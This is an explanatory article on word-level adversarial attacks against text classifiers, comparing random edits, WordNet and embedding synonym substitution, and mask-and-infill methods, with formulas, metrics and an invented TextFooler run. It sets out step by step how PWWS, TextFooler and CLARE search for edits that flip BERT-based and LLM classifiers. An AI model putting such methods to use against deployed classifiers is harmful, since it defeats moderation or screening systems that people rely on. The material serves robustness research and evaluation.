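# Word-level attacks on text classifiers: random edits, synonym substitution and mask-and-infill compared

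## What a word-level attack is and how its success is counted

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of four topics for a news article. A word-level attack changes a few words in a text so that the classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier based on BERT, a widely used language model, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", it labelled the phrase negative with 100% confidence.

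Researchers use word-level attacks to find weaknesses in classifiers and to produce training data that might repair them. They usually report a success rate, which is the share of texts for which the attack caused a wrong classification. It is harder to determine how many of these successes would still count if the altered text had to keep its meaning and read naturally, and the answer depends a good deal on how researchers define those two requirements.

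### The definition, and why text makes it hard

Here f is the classifier under attack, called the target classifier, and x = x₁x₂…xₙ is a text of n words whose right label is y. We assume that f labels the text correctly, so f(x) = y. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the attack CLARE, adds that the changes should be minimal and that human readers should still give x′ the label y. An adversarial example that meets the second condition is valid.

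An attack can check whether f(x′) differs from y with one request to the classifier, but a person has to judge whether y is still the right label. An attack that tries hundreds of edits on each of a thousand texts produces too many candidates for people to check, so attack designers use a computable test instead. Li and colleagues require sim(x′, x) > ℓ, where sim is a similarity score from a neural network and ℓ is a threshold the experimenter picks. A text can pass this test even if its right label has changed.

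The idea of an adversarial example came from image classification. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page on natural language processing (NLP), shows a picture of a pig that a classifier takes for an airliner after a small change to the pixels. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so the change can be too slight for the eye to notice. Words are discrete, so a reader could notice any change to a text, such as replacing "perfect" with another word. Some attacks keep the text looking similar by introducing typing errors, while word-level attacks mostly try to keep its meaning similar.

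Sameness of meaning is a matter of degree. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, doubt that any two words mean exactly the same thing: "H2O" and "water" name the same substance, but only "water" suits a hiking guide. Words with similar meanings can also convey different attitudes, as "innocent" and "naive" do. Sentiment labels describe attitude, so a sentiment classifier that changes its label when "naive" replaces "innocent" may be correct.

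### What the attacker can see

Some attacks, called white-box attacks, need access to the internals of the target classifier. With that access, an attacker can compute gradients, which estimate how much a change to each word would raise the classifier's error. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, that this takes one backward pass through the network, while testing every edit separately would take many forward passes. White-box attacks suit developers who are examining their own models.

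An outside attacker can only send texts to the classifier and read its output. Each text sent is a query. If the classifier returns a score for every label, the attacker can rank edits that have not yet changed the label. For example, an edit that lowers the score for "positive" from 0.99 to 0.70 is worth keeping and building on. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, classify three of the attacks covered here, PWWS, TextFooler and CLARE, as soft-label attacks, meaning that they use these scores.

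In the label-only (or hard-label) setting, the classifier returns only its chosen label. The texts with scores of 0.99 and 0.70 are both labelled "positive", and the attacker can't tell whether an edit has helped until the label flips. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) presents an early attack for this setting. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares label-only attacks with a limit of 100 queries, on older classifiers and on large language models such as Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

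The term "black-box" covers both the soft-label and the label-only setting, so it doesn't specify how much the attacker sees. Li and colleagues, for instance, call their setting black-box, but CLARE needs the classifier's scores to run.

### The four parts of an attack

Published attacks share many of their components. Morris and colleagues divided each attack into four parts and wrote TextAttack, a software library in which users can combine these parts freely.

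- The goal function determines whether an altered text counts as a success. For classifiers the goal is usually any wrong label (an untargeted attack); a targeted attack demands one particular wrong label.
- The transformation takes a text and returns a list of edited versions.
- The constraints go through that list and return a yes or no for each version. They may concern meaning, grammar, the number of changes, or whether a reader would find the text suspicious.
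- The search method decides which permitted edits to try and in what order, and it stops when the goal function reports success or no permitted edit remains.

TextFooler produced the "spotless" example in the earlier phrase about the actor. Its goal function here accepts any label except "positive", and its transformation proposes words of similar meaning. The candidates below are invented, but the procedure broadly follows TextFooler's. For "perfect", the transformation might return "spotless", "ideal" and "perfection". The constraints reject "perfection" because it is a noun and "perfect" is an adjective here. They also prevent changes to function words such as "by" and "the". Another constraint compares the whole altered phrase with the original.

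The search method first ranks the words by how much each one affects the classifier's score. It removes "perfect", "performance" and "actor" one at a time and queries the classifier after each removal. Suppose the score for "positive" falls most when "perfect" is removed. The search then tries the permitted replacements for that word. Replacing it with "spotless" changes the classifier's answer to "negative", so the attack ends with one word changed. If no replacement had flipped the label, the search would have kept the one that lowered the "positive" score most and moved on to the next word in the ranking.

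TextAttack is a library for running attacks, not an attack itself. TextFooler is one choice of the four parts, and TextAttack calls its own version of such a choice a recipe. The library held 16 attacks in 2020, and the current documentation lists 24. The claim that "TextAttack fooled the model" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the recipe. Users can also swap a single part. Morris and colleagues point out that, with a different goal function, TextFooler's other three parts can be used to attack a translation system.

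An attack's success rate can rise simply because its constraints are looser. Roth and colleagues observe that an attacker succeeds most often when any word may replace any other, but that the resulting text is very likely to be ungrammatical and to lose its meaning. Every constraint trades some successes for better text. The recipes implement their constraints differently and use different thresholds, so the TextAttack documentation advises against comparing them without modification.

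### Where the new words come from

An attack can delete a word or swap two without adding new ones. Many attacks that do need new words take them from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that records which words are synonyms. WordNet lists synonyms for each sense of a word, but a simple lookup does not identify which sense is meant. A "mouse", for example, may be a rodent or a computer device. Roth and colleagues find that, for this reason, replacements from such lists often read strangely in context.

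Word embeddings offer a second source. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that represents a word, and it rests on the observation that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with counts from Wikipedia. Near "digital" the words "computer", "data" and "pie" occur 1,670, 1,683 and 5 times; near "information", 3,325, 3,982 and 5 times; near "cherry", 2, 8 and 442 times. Each triple is a vector, and the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

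cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. From these three counts the cosine of "digital" and "information" comes to 0.996, and that of "cherry" and "information" to 0.018. The embeddings in actual use have many more dimensions, and a learning algorithm usually produces them instead of a plain count.

Words with nearby embeddings can differ in meaning. "Fast" and "slow" appear in similar contexts, and so do "English" and "Australian", as Roth and colleagues point out. An attack that took its replacements from ordinary embeddings could therefore reverse a text's meaning and still count as a success. Counter-fitted embeddings, which TextFooler uses, reduce this risk through a further processing step that moves the vectors of synonyms together and those of antonyms apart. They still have only one vector per word, regardless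 of its sense, so the problem with "mouse" remains.

Masked language models, such as BERT and its relative RoBERTa, learn from large amounts of text to predict a hidden word from the words on either side. If the last word of "The movie is fantastic" is hidden, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and "amazing" will rank high. Roth and colleagues report that this method finds better replacements than the others, but makes the attack slower and uses more memory. Because the prediction does not use the hidden word itself, a replacement can fit the context and still change the meaning, as "terrible" would in the movie example. CLARE, which masks words and fills the gaps in this way, therefore needs a separate similarity test.

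### Attack and augmentation

The same sources of words are also used for data augmentation, in which a developer enlarges a small set of labelled texts with altered copies that keep the original labels. EDA ("easy data augmentation"), a well-known method, makes these copies by random edits. Some copies have WordNet synonyms substituted or inserted, and others have words deleted or reordered.

TextAttack offers EDA, plain WordNet replacement, embedding replacement and CLARE as augmentation recipes. It builds each from transformations and constraints alone, with no goal function or target classifier. TextAttack's *Augmenter Class*, the code that runs the recipes, picks at random among the permitted edits until it has changed the required share of words, by default 10%. "CLARE" can therefore refer to either an augmentation recipe or an attack. Both fill masked gaps with a language model, but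 only the attack looks for the filling that does the most harm to the classifier's prediction.

Random choice also doesn't ensure that the label stays correct. TextAttack's *Augmenter Recipes CommandLine Use* shows sample output in which the embedding recipe changes "a refreshingly different slice of asian cinema" to "a pleasantly several slice of asia cinema". The recipe copies the label "positive" without checking it.

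The methods compared here differ in where they get new words and whether they use the classifier's outputs to choose among them. The table also includes BAE and BERT-Attack, two methods from about the same time as CLARE that take their new words from BERT, and PivotAttack, the label-only method of Liang and colleagues.

| Source of the new words | Choice without the classifier (augmentation) | Choice guided by the classifier's answers (attack) |
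|---|---|---|
| None: words deleted or reordered | EDA, in part | none of the methods compared here |
| WordNet synonyms | WordNet replacement; EDA, in part | PWWS |
| Neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings | Embedding replacement | TextFooler; PivotAttack (labels only) |
| Masked language model | CLARE as an augmentation recipe | CLARE as an attack; BAE; BERT-Attack |

Moving from the middle column to the right-hand one greatly changes the odds. With 50 candidates for each of 20 words, an attack can choose among 1,000 one-word edits, and it needs only one that works. An augmentation recipe picks its edits without checking the classifier's output, so any misclassification that results is due to chance.

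Guidance also has a drawback, which is that it favours edits that change the correct label. One of the candidate replacements for a word in a positive review may actually make the review less positive. A sound classifier will lower its score for that candidate, and a search that looks for falling scores will tend to find it. The constraints have to counteract this tendency.

### Counting the successes

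Suppose an experimenter tests a classifier on 1,000 texts and it labels 950 of them correctly. The attack passes over the other 50, which the classifier already gets wrong, and finds adversarial examples for 760 of the 950. Then

attack success rate = 760 / 950 = 80%,

accuracy under attack = (950 − 760) / 1,000 = 19%.

The success rate counts only the texts the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, while accuracy under attack covers the whole test set and so also depends on the classifier's original accuracy. If A is the original accuracy and S the success rate, accuracy under attack is A × (1 − S). With A = 0.95 and S = 0.80, this gives 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19.

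TextAttack's introductory page reports a real attack on a film-review classifier. The classifier had labelled 157 of 200 texts correctly, and DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters, flipped 128 of those correct labels. The success rate, 81.5%, was close to that of the invented example, but accuracy under attack was only 14.5% because this classifier was 78.5% accurate before the attack.

Neither figure accounts for validity. If human readers judged that half of the 760 altered texts no longer deserved their old label, 380 valid adversarial examples would be left, and the success rate would drop from 80% to 40%. Most published success rates omit this correction.

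Success rates depend on the automatic constraints. Chen and colleagues count a flipped label as a success only if the share of changed words stays below a maximum, the altered text's similarity to the original stays above a minimum, and the attack stays within its query budget. Relaxing any of these limits will probably produce more successes from the same attack on the same classifier, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the limits are reported with it.

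### Measuring closeness and fluency

Beside the success rate, papers usually report how much the attack altered the texts. The modification rate is the percentage of words changed. For attacks that only replace words, Liang and colleagues define it as

Pert(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1(xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ),

where the term in the sum is 1 if the word at position i has changed and 0 otherwise. One new word in the five-word phrase about the actor gives 20%. CLARE also inserts words and merges pairs of them, after which the positions no longer line up. Li and colleagues count an insertion as one change, and a merger as one or two according to whether one of the merged words survives.

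Sentence similarity applies the cosine from the section on embeddings to whole texts. A sentence encoder, most often the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each text into a vector, and the cosine between the two vectors is used to estimate how similar the texts are in meaning. Roth and colleagues do not think such automatic measures are close to human judgement yet. Li and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, use the same kind of similarity score both as a constraint during the attack and as a measure of quality afterwards. Every successful text has therefore already passed a similarity test, so a high average score partly results from that filter.

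Software can also check grammar. Li and colleagues count how many more errors the program LanguageTool finds in the altered text than in the original.

For fluency the standard measure is perplexity. A language model gives each word a probability in view of the words before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Longer texts have smaller products, so perplexity corrects for length:

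PPL(x) = P(x₁x₂…xₙ)^(−1/n).

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Li and colleagues compute perplexity with a small version of GPT-2 and report 51.5 for Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses before any attack. A clumsy substitution makes the text less probable and raises the perplexity.

Li and colleagues average all these quality measures over successful attacks only, so the averages for two attacks are comparable only if they cover the same texts. If one attack succeeds only on texts where one new word is enough, and another also succeeds on harder texts by using five, the second will have a higher modification rate and probably worse perplexity, even if both produce identical results on the easy texts.

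Perplexity also does not measure faithfulness to the original. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives word probabilities from a small collection of questions put to a restaurant guide, for a model that looks back only one word. If the end of the sentence is counted as a fifth prediction, "I want English food" has a probability of 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.00003, and a perplexity of about 8.0. Replacing "English" with "Chinese" lowers the perplexity to about 5.6, so the new sentence counts as more fluent even though it asks for a different kind of food.

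## Random edits and WordNet synonyms

EDA has the fewest safeguards for meaning and fluency of the methods compared here. Wei and Zou (2019) proposed its four kinds of random edit for enlarging small training sets, and other researchers later used them as a baseline for attacks. Because the edits don't depend on the target classifier, this baseline gives a rough idea of how often a classifier misclassifies altered texts when nobody is searching for its weak points.

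### The four operations

To make an altered copy of a sentence, Wei and Zou pick one of four operations at random. A parameter α sets how heavily the operation edits. For a sentence of l words, three of the operations make

n = αl

edits. Longer sentences get more edits because, in Wei and Zou's view, they can absorb more noise before their label changes. The remaining operation, random deletion, removes each word with probability p = α. For a text of 20 words and α = 0.1, this gives n = 2 and p = 0.1.

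Wei and Zou illustrate the operations with a 13-word line of film criticism: "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life."

- Synonym replacement substitutes a random WordNet synonym for each of n randomly chosen words. It leaves out stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "of" and "not". In the example, "sad" becomes "lamentable", "back" becomes "backward" and "roads" becomes "road". A 20-word text would get two new words and normally keep its length.
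- Random insertion takes a synonym of a random word in the sentence, again leaving out stop words, and puts it at a random position. It does this n times. Here "funniness", a synonym of "comedy", lands between "on" and "the". A 20-word text would grow to 22 words.
- Random swap exchanges the positions of two random words, n times. The end of the example becomes "on roads back the of life". Two swaps in a 20-word text move up to four words.
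- Random deletion removes "comedy", "played" and "back" from the example, which leaves "A sad, superior human out on the roads of life." A 20-word text loses two words on average, but the number varies. About 12% of copies lose nothing, and about 13% lose four words or more.

The synonym example is more heavily edited than it would be under Wei and Zou's usual settings, since α = 0.1 gives only one replacement in a 13-word sentence. They recommend α = 0.05 for training sets of 500 or 2,000 sentences and α = 0.1 for sets of 5,000 or more.

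Wei and Zou's published code for *EDA* (2019) departs from this description. By default it makes three edited copies with each of the four operations, shuffles the twelve, keeps nine and adds the original. It also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and digits. For replacement, insertion and swapping, it makes at least one edit however short the sentence is, so it replaces 14% of the words in a seven-word sentence although α is nominally 10%.

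### WordNet's senses

Two of the four operations depend on WordNet, a database that represents each sense of a word by a set of synonyms with that sense, called a synset (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). The documentation for the software library Wn lists "cab" and "taxi" as two words in one synset (*The Structure of a Wordnet*). "Bank" belongs to at least two synsets, one for the financial institution and one for the sloping land beside a river.

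According to *Information in WordNet*, a documentation page, the words in a synset are interchangeable "in some context", which may not be the context of the sentence being edited. A word can also appear in several synsets and as more than one part of speech.

WordNet 3.0 contains 155,287 words and phrases in 117,659 synsets, according to its *wnstats* page. Only about 17% of the entries have more than one sense, but ordinary sentences are far more ambiguous than that figure suggests, because common words tend to have several senses and much of the dictionary consists of rare terms with only one. Ambiguous nouns average 2.79 senses and ambiguous verbs 3.57. These averages treat each part of speech separately, so they don't combine the senses of "back" as a noun, verb, adjective and adverb.

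Wei and Zou's code looks up every synset that contains a word, pools their members into one list and draws from it at random, regardless of which sense the sentence uses. "Trunk" can mean part of a car, a tree, a human body or an elephant, so its list contains both "torso" and "proboscis". If a word has three senses with four different synonyms each, a random draw comes from the right sense one time in three. If the program replaces two such words, both replacements come from the right sense one time in nine.

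The film-review example has this problem. "Backward" is a synonym of "back" as a direction, but "back roads" are remote roads. "Lamentable" is a synonym of "sad" in "a sad state of affairs", where "sad" means regrettable. The original line is praise and uses "sad" to describe the comedy's mood, so changing the word to "lamentable" introduces a criticism of the comedy.

### TextAttack's two recipes

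The TextAttack library has one recipe for WordNet replacement alone and another for EDA. Both use TextAttack's *Word Swap by swapping synonyms in WordNet*, which also pools the synonyms from every sense of a word. It discards phrases and the original word, but doesn't check the sense or part of speech of the remaining synonyms.

TextAttack's WordNet recipe returns one altered copy by default. It rounds the number of changes down, with a minimum of one, so at the usual rate of 10% of words, a 20-word text gets two changes. Two constraints prevent the recipe from changing the same word twice or replacing a stop word. It doesn't test similarity, but the library's embedding recipe requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the old and new words, and its CLARE augmentation recipe requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.7.

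The two programs also choose words differently. Wei and Zou's code picks a word first and then one of its synonyms, so every eligible word has an equal chance. TextAttack lists all the permitted one-word edits and picks one at random. If one word has 18 synonyms and another has two, the first is nine times as likely to be changed. Words with many senses tend to have long pooled lists, so TextAttack's random choice favours the words most likely to get a synonym from the wrong sense.

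The EDA recipe returns four copies by default, one from each operation. Its deletion step removes a fixed number of words, always two from a 20-word text, while Wei and Zou's version removes a varying number. Its swap step counts both exchanged words toward the limit on changed words, so it makes only one exchange in a 20-word text, where Wei and Zou's code would make two. Results reported for "EDA" may therefore come from somewhat different procedures.

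TextAttack's EDA recipe attaches the stop-word constraint to all four operations, but the code applies the constraint only to transformations that replace one word with another. Other transformations can edit any word, so the recipe can delete or move "not", even though "not" is a stop word. Wei and Zou's code also allows this, because only its synonym replacement uses the stop-word list.

Unguided WordNet replacement is easy to turn into an attack. An example in TextAttack's documentation does this by adding a goal function and a greedy search, which keeps the most damaging edit at each step. The attack can change up to 75% of the words. PWWS also combines WordNet synonyms with a guided search.

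### What each operation keeps and loses

The operations damage a text in different ways. In the table, "label word" means the word that most determines the right label, such as "superior" in the film-review line.

| Operation | Word order | Vocabulary | Grammar | Negation | Label word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Kept | Some words replaced | May break if the synonym is another part of speech | "No" and "not" protected | May give way to a weaker word or one from another sense |
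| Random insertion | Original words keep their relative order | All original words kept, new ones added | Usually breaks at the insertion | Kept, but a new word may separate "not" from what it negates | Kept, possibly beside a misplaced synonym |
| Random swap | Lost at the swapped positions | Kept | Usually breaks | Kept, but "not" may now negate something else | Kept, but possibly in another role |
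| Random deletion | Remaining words keep their order | Some words lost | Often breaks | May disappear | May disappear |

Broken grammar usually doesn't change the label. "On roads back the of life" is nonsense, but a reader can still tell that the reviewer liked the film. Edits that leave a fluent sentence are often more serious. Deleting "not" from "This is not a good film" gives "This is a good film", which has the opposite label. Swapping "good" and "bad" can also reverse the meaning, as when "The acting is good, not bad" becomes "The acting is bad, not good". A check on vocabulary alone would miss this change because both sentences contain the same words.

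Such a swap is rare. In a 20-word text, two random swaps have about a 1% chance of exchanging that particular pair. Losing a negation is more common. If a 20-word negative review depends on one "not", each copy made by deletion at α = 0.1 has a 10% chance of losing it. Wei and Zou's default of nine copies includes two or three made by deletion, so about one such review in five gets at least one copy that has lost its "not" but that the program still labels negative.

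Deletion can also leave a text without a clear label. Deleting "superior" from the film-review line leaves "A sad human comedy played out on the back roads of life", which could come from a favourable review or a neutral plot summary.

Even synonym replacement does not protect every negation. Wei and Zou's code removes apostrophes before it looks for stop words, so "can't" becomes "cant", which is not on the list. "Cant" is also an English word for jargon, and WordNet lists "slang" as a synonym, so the program could turn "I can't recommend it" into "i slang recommend it". A similar failure appears in Morris and colleagues' sample output for the embedding recipe, which uses the same stop-word constraint as the WordNet recipe. The original review says that words "cannot adequately describe" a film director's vision, and one altered copy replaces "cannot" with "significant".

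### Wei and Zou's evidence that labels survive

To test whether their edits preserve labels, Wei and Zou trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word, on only the original sentences from the Pro-Con dataset. The dataset's sentences average seven words and carry one of two labels. Wei and Zou then made nine altered copies of each test sentence, ran the originals and copies through the network, and recorded the output of its last dense layer for each. This output is a vector that summarises the text shortly before the network assigns a label.

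Wei and Zou then used t-SNE, which plots vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbours tend to stay close. The altered sentences appeared tightly grouped around their originals. They concluded that most of the altered sentences had kept their labels.

The plot shows how the edits affected the network, not whether a reader would still give the sentences the same labels. If "not" has little effect on the network, "a good film" and "not a good film" will have similar vectors, and the label will seem preserved although it has changed. A valid adversarial example keeps its correct label but may appear far from its original because the network's prediction has changed.

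Training also encourages the clustering that Wei and Zou observed, because the network learns to separate the two labels and its last layers can discard details that don't help with this. A copy that receives the same prediction as its original will often land nearby for that reason alone. Wei and Zou don't count the copies that fell elsewhere, and the two-dimensional plot doesn't preserve the original distances exactly. A direct test would be to have people label a random sample of the altered sentences without seeing the originals, and to measure how often their labels match those copied from the originals.

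Indirect evidence suggests that heavy editing can change a sentence's correct label. Wei and Zou found that high values of α for synonym replacement and deletion made the trained classifiers worse. They suggest that too many replacements change a sentence's identity, and that a sentence missing up to half its words is probably unintelligible. This supports their preference for small α, but it doesn't show how many labels change at α = 0.1.

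Wei and Zou acknowledge that an EDA operation can change a text's correct label, but argue that deep learning tolerates a good deal of label noise. That is a reasonable defence of EDA as augmentation, where correctly labelled copies may outweigh the few bad ones. It doesn't justify EDA as an attack baseline, because when an edit changes the correct label and the classifier predicts the new one, that correct prediction is counted as a successful attack.

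The number of copies matters as well. Suppose each random copy has a probability q of changing the classifier's answer, independently of the others. With k copies, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 0.05, this is 5% for one copy, 19% for four and 37% for nine. In practice, some texts are easier to flip than others, so copies of the same text are not independent, but the success rate still rises with every extra copy. Trying nine copies and keeping any that works is a small random search, so experimenters should report the number of copies with the success rate.

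### REDA and AEDA

*Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge and Token-level Text Augmentation* (Wang, 2023) presents REDA ("revised EDA"), a later variant that addresses particular faults in EDA. REDA prevents the duplicates that EDA can return, for instance when a word has no synonyms or a second swap undoes the first. When a word occurs several times, EDA's synonym replacement changes every occurrence but counts them as one edit, while REDA changes one occurrence at a time. REDA also places an inserted synonym directly after the word it came from, and adds a fifth operation, Random Mix, which combines two to four of the others.

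REDA rounds the number of edits to the nearest whole number, so it may leave very short texts unchanged. At an editing rate of 0.1, for example, it deletes nothing from a text of five words or fewer. Unlike REDA, EDA requires at least one edit, which affects short sentences most.

These changes don't stop REDA from deleting a negation or choosing the wrong sense of a word. Wang also built a version that generates at least 20 times as many copies as it needs and keeps those to which a language model assigns the highest probability. He tested both versions on deciding whether two questions have the same intent, a task in which small changes of meaning matter. He found no general benefit from the edits, and the language model made little difference. Such a filter can remove garbled text, but not fluent copies in which a negation has been deleted.

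In *AEDA*, Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) argue that deletion and substitution can lose information and change a text's label, so their method only inserts punctuation. It picks a random number from 1 up to a third of the text's word count, then inserts that many marks at random positions, choosing from six kinds. A 20-word text gets between one and six marks. One of their altered versions of EDA's example ends "on the back roads; of life;."

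AEDA keeps every word in its original order, so it can't drop a negation or substitute a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. An inserted question mark could still alter a sentence's tone, but AEDA is much less likely than EDA to change the label. The copies look odd, and because no words change, a classifier's errors on them show its sensitivity to punctuation but reveal little about how it responds to new words.

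## Synonym substitution guided by the classifier's answers

EDA and AEDA edit text without querying a target classifier. PWWS, TextFooler and the genetic attack substitute near-synonyms and send each altered text to the classifier, so they can discard the edits that fail and build on the ones that help. These three attacks differ in how they rank words and in what they accept as a synonym.

### Random draws, exhaustive search and greedy search

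Suppose that a fraction q of the permitted one-word edits to a text flips the classifier's label. By the formula used earlier for repeated EDA copies, m independent random draws include at least one such edit with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If a single draw succeeds with probability q = 2%, the chance that at least one draw succeeds is 18% with ten draws and about 87% with 100. An attack with 100 queries is therefore far more likely to succeed than an augmentation recipe that makes a single copy, although both draw from the same edits.

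Some of these flips may be correct predictions. If 2% of the permitted edits to each text changed its correct label, 100 random draws from those edits would flip the prediction on about 87% of texts, even for a classifier that never makes a mistake.

For many texts, no single edit flips the label, so the attack has to combine several. Trying every combination is infeasible. If each of 20 words has 10 candidate replacements, each position has 11 options including the original word, which gives 11²⁰ (about 6.7 × 10²⁰) possible texts. Testing them all at 1,000 queries a second would take about 21 billion years. Even allowing at most three changed words leaves more than 1.1 million texts.

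A greedy search decides on one word at a time and never revisits a decision. With 20 words and 10 candidates for each, it needs at most 221 queries: one for the original text, 20 to rank the words and 20 × 10 = 200 to test the candidates. It can miss a pair of edits that would work together if neither lowers the score alone.

### PWWS

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, which takes candidate synonyms from WordNet and uses the classifier's scores to choose among them and to decide the order of replacement. Let P(y | x) be the score that the classifier gives the correct label y for the text x = w₁w₂…wₙ. The attack runs as follows.

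1. For each word wᵢ, it tries every WordNet synonym in the original text and keeps the one that lowers P(y | x) most. The size of that drop is ΔPᵢ.
2. It replaces wᵢ with a marker for an unknown word and records how far the score falls. This fall, Sᵢ, is the word's saliency.
3. It gives each word the priority

   Hᵢ = (e^{Sᵢ} / Σₖ e^{Sₖ}) × ΔPᵢ.

4. It makes the chosen substitutions in descending order of H until the label changes.

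The fraction in step 3 is a softmax, which turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. Within one text, saliencies can differ by at most 1, so the largest weight is at most e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest. The drops ΔPᵢ can differ by a much larger factor, so they usually affect the order more than the saliencies do.

PWWS tests each synonym in the original text and doesn't test it again after other words have changed. Two synonyms that each lower the score by 0.2 on their own may together lower it by much less than 0.4, and the attack then has to change more words than it would if the drops added up.

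PWWS does little to preserve meaning. Ren and colleagues want altered texts to be correct in spelling and grammar and close in meaning to the originals, but they rely on WordNet for this and set no minimum similarity or limit on the number of changes. TextAttack's version adds only the two constraints from its plain WordNet recipe, which prevent it from changing a word twice or changing stop words. In one of Ren and colleagues' samples, a positive review calls a film "funny as hell". PWWS changes "funny" to "laughable", and the classifier labels the review negative. "Laughable" is a synonym of "funny" in one sense, but it usually expresses contempt.

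If a word is a named entity, such as a person, place or number, PWWS adds to the possible replacements the most frequent entity of the same type that doesn't occur in texts with the right label. This entity isn't a synonym, and the classifier may well associate it with another label. In another sample, a reviewer gives a film "1/10", and PWWS flips the label to positive by changing the mark to "7". The entity rule probably supplied this number, since other attacks in the same comparison also turn a 3, an 8 and a 10 into 7. The review later calls the mark the lowest available, so a reader would still take the review as negative, but the attack has removed one of the clearest signs of that.

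To see what the guidance adds, Ren and colleagues also replaced words with random WordNet synonyms until the label changed. Random substitution lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network for IMDB film reviews to 45% after changing 22% of the words, while PWWS lowered it to 5.5% after changing 3.8%. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), PWWS and the genetic attack did better than simpler substitution attacks in most comparisons but not all. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) still uses PWWS, on the grounds that people are less likely to notice its changes.

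### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which ranks the words before it looks for any substitutes. It deletes each word in turn and measures the effect. If F_y(x) is the score for the right label and x∖wᵢ is the text without word i, the importance of the word is

Iᵢ = F_y(x) − F_y(x∖wᵢ),

provided that the label stays the same. If the deletion changes the label to z, TextFooler adds the rise in the score for z, F_z(x∖wᵢ) − F_z(x). With two labels whose scores add up to 1, this rise equals the fall in the other score, so the addition doubles the word's importance. In an early draft, *TextFool*, the same researchers had replaced each word with an unknown-word marker, as PWWS does.

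Much of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words. When Jin and colleagues attacked words in random order instead, while changing the same share of words, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the full attack.

After ranking the words, TextFooler drops the stop words. TextAttack's copy of the stop-word list includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack can't replace these negations, but it doesn't include "hardly" or "barely". TextFooler then takes the remaining words in order of importance and does the following for each.

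1. It collects up to N words whose vectors have a cosine above δ with the vector of the original word.
2. It keeps those with the same part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and keeps those for which the sentence similarity exceeds a threshold ε. The similarity comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder.
4. It queries the classifier. If any candidate flips the label, TextFooler chooses the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it makes the substitution that lowers the right label's score most, if any lowers it, and goes on to the next word.

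The vectors in step 1 are counter-fitted embeddings. Mrkšić and colleagues' counter-fitting method adjusts trained word vectors using known pairs of synonyms and antonyms. Jin and colleagues chose a set that had the best results at the time on SimLex-999, a test of how well vectors match people's judgements of word similarity.

Some neighbours are still poor synonyms, so the later filters matter. One film review mentions "melrose place", a television series. With the sentence-similarity test off, TextFooler changed "place" to "mise". With the test on, it chose "spot", which is a better synonym but still spoils the name. The part-of-speech filter also lets through synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Jin and colleagues report that "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money", which the filter allowed because both words are verbs.

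### A greedy run on a short review

The following example uses TextFooler's procedure, but the review and all the scores are invented. A sentiment classifier gives the review "A charming film with a clever script and a wonderful cast" a score of 0.96 for "positive" and changes its label to "negative" when that score falls below 0.5.

TextFooler deletes each of the 11 words in turn. After it has removed the stop words from the ranking, six words remain.

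| Deleted word | Score for "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| charming | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| clever | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| script | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| cast | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The attack starts with "wonderful". The part-of-speech filter rejects "wonderfully" without querying the classifier, and the four candidates in the first row of the next table pass every filter. Each later row starts from the text with the earlier substitutions in place.

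| Word | Permitted candidates and scores for "positive" | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | magnificent 0.95, marvellous 0.93, terrific 0.90, wondrous 0.81 | wondrous |
| charming | delightful 0.82, lovely 0.77, cute 0.63 | cute |
| clever | ingenious 0.64, smart 0.57, cunning 0.41, crafty 0.36 | cunning |

In the last row, two candidates flip the label. "Crafty" gives the lower score, but suppose the text with "cunning" has a sentence similarity of 0.93 to the original and the text with "crafty" has 0.90. TextFooler then chooses "cunning" and returns "A cute film with a cunning script and a wondrous cast". It has used 1 + 11 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 23 queries and changed 27% of the words.

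Most readers would probably still call this review positive, so it would count as a valid adversarial example. But the praise has become weaker and odder. "Delightful" and "magnificent" preserved the tone better, so they barely changed the score and the search did not choose them.

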